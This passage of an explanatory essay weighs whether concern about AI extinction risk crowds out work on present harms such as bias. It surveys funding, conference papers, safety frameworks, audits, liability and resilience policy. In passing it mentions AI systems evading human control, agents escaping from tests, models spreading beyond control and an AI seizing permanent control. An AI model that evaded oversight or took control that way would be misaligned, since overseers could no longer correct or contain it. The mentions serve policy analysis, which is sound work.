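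- Funding: the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- Environmentalism: campaigners rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing. Grunewald doubts that this comparison helps, because few environmentalists care only about present harms.

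Grunewald concludes that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms, or money for addressing them, up to that point, but admits that each kind of evidence is weak. The search analysis assumes that no hidden third factor affected both subjects. The evidence from grants is more persuasive, but foundations often take months to decide, so money promised in August 2023 may reflect the previous year's priorities.

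Research papers give a longer record. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics papers | 318 (about 5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety overtook ethics even though the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose slightly. Safety's extra share must therefore have come from other kinds of AI research. Even so, ethics might have grown faster if fewer young researchers had chosen safety.

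Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them. The count probably understates work on catastrophe, because companies and research institutes publish much of it outside conferences, which is also why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect safety papers from laboratories. Still, it suggests that fear of extinction has not led to many conference papers on the subject.

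Official documents and company rules show clearer signs of narrowing. The International AI Safety Report 2026 omits bias, privacy and copyright. Silva and Oduro found that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, so a model that treated Black users worse would not set off the safeguards that a model with dangerous biological knowledge would. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

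The EU delayed many duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring and welfare software, but not those on what it calls systemic risk. This is what one would expect if the distraction argument were right, but it could also be because the high-risk rules affect far more companies, which had reason to lobby for a delay, and because the technical standards for those rules were late.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that work on present harms has shrunk. Some influential institutions have narrowed their definition of "safety", and people who study discrimination have reason to object. Showing that talk of extinction caused this narrowing would require comparing similar legislatures or funders that heard different amounts of it, and none of these works makes that comparison.

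### Measures that help with both

If present harms and existential risks share causes, some remedies should work for both. Brauner and Chan identify two shared causes: developers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them without enough checks. They recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over the supply of computing power and data, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects.

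*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) shows that people with very different expectations can agree on part of this list. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, while "AI as normal technology" is the view that AI will change society more gradually, as electricity did. The recommendations shared by both sides include openness from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

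An audit helps with both present harms and existential risk only if the auditor looks for both. Outside testers have found racial bias in facial recognition by comparing error rates between groups. Testing whether a model evades human control requires different methods and experts. If a law requires an audit without saying what it should cover, the audit could easily leave out one of these kinds of testing.

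Incident reporting has the same limitation. The OECD's definition of an incident covers both violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure, so one reporting system could receive both a complaint about a benefits algorithm and a report of agents escaping from a test. For existential risk, near misses matter most because nobody can learn from the catastrophe itself. A system that collected only harms that had already happened would help people with present complaints but give very little warning of anything worse.

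Making developers pay for the damage they cause would give them a reason to prevent harm of any kind, but this reason gets weaker as the possible damage grows. Suppose that a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage:

expected damage = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

expected payment = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The company can't pay more than it has, so it would bear only a hundredth of the cost it imposes on others. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap. After an extinction there would be no court and no one to compensate, so liability works best for ordinary harms and for the smaller disasters that might come before a larger one.

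### Resilience

Audits and liability are meant to prevent harm, but society also needs to cope when prevention fails. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes it as the central goal of AI policy. A hospital that can still treat patients when its software stops working is more resilient to both an ordinary fault and a cyberattack that is part of a much larger crisis.

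Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. People who take only AI's power seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, while those who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing institutions against change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on every model being safe.

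Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that resilience gets too little money because the funder bears the cost while the benefits are spread across society. If one company funds a shared emergency plan, for example, its competitors benefit for free. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance who will do what in an emergency.

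ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", about 125 times what the ten foundations promised in 2023. But more than 50 experts could not agree on what "resilience" means. Their definitions included restoring deleted files and having records to show regulators. The size of the commitment is therefore a poor guide to how much will reach people whom AI has harmed.

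Resilience also reduces some existential risks. Vaccine factories and well-ventilated buildings could help people survive a pandemic that might otherwise have ended civilisation, though they would not help against an AI system that had already taken permanent control.

### Where the two concerns conflict

Some measures against one kind of harm make the other worse. The clearest example is limiting developers' freedom to publish their models for anyone to download and change. Richards and colleagues accept that such limits make sense if the aim is to prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control. But the same limits can make it harder for outsiders to examine a model for bias, and can help a few companies dominate the market. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) raises a similar worry about licences and expensive compliance rules, which large laboratories can afford more easily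 than small ones.

Inside a laboratory, work on present harms can also take engineers' time away from work on control. Swoboda and colleagues mention cleaning training data to remove prejudice and abuse. This is a sensible way to reduce present harm, but on some accounts of existential risk it would be ineffective against that risk, because a model trained on clean data could still pursue the wrong goal.

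Building resilience to AI's dangers also competes with restricting AI itself. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that because these dangers can surprise even AI's developers, governments are justified in using "extraordinary" powers to stop companies releasing some products. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies that governments should strengthen society's defences instead, because trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading would be more burdensome and less effective. It concedes that attackers can use a new ability at once, without the slow changes ordinary businesses have to make.

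That concession matters most for abilities that people could use to kill many others before any defence is ready. A government can let developers publish a voice-cloning model and require banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, because the frauds are limited and the banks can adapt. If a model could help someone design a pandemic pathogen, it would be safer to hold it back until vaccines and other defences were in place, even if that somewhat reduced openness and competition. Waiting leaves the government free to allow publication later, whereas no one can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.
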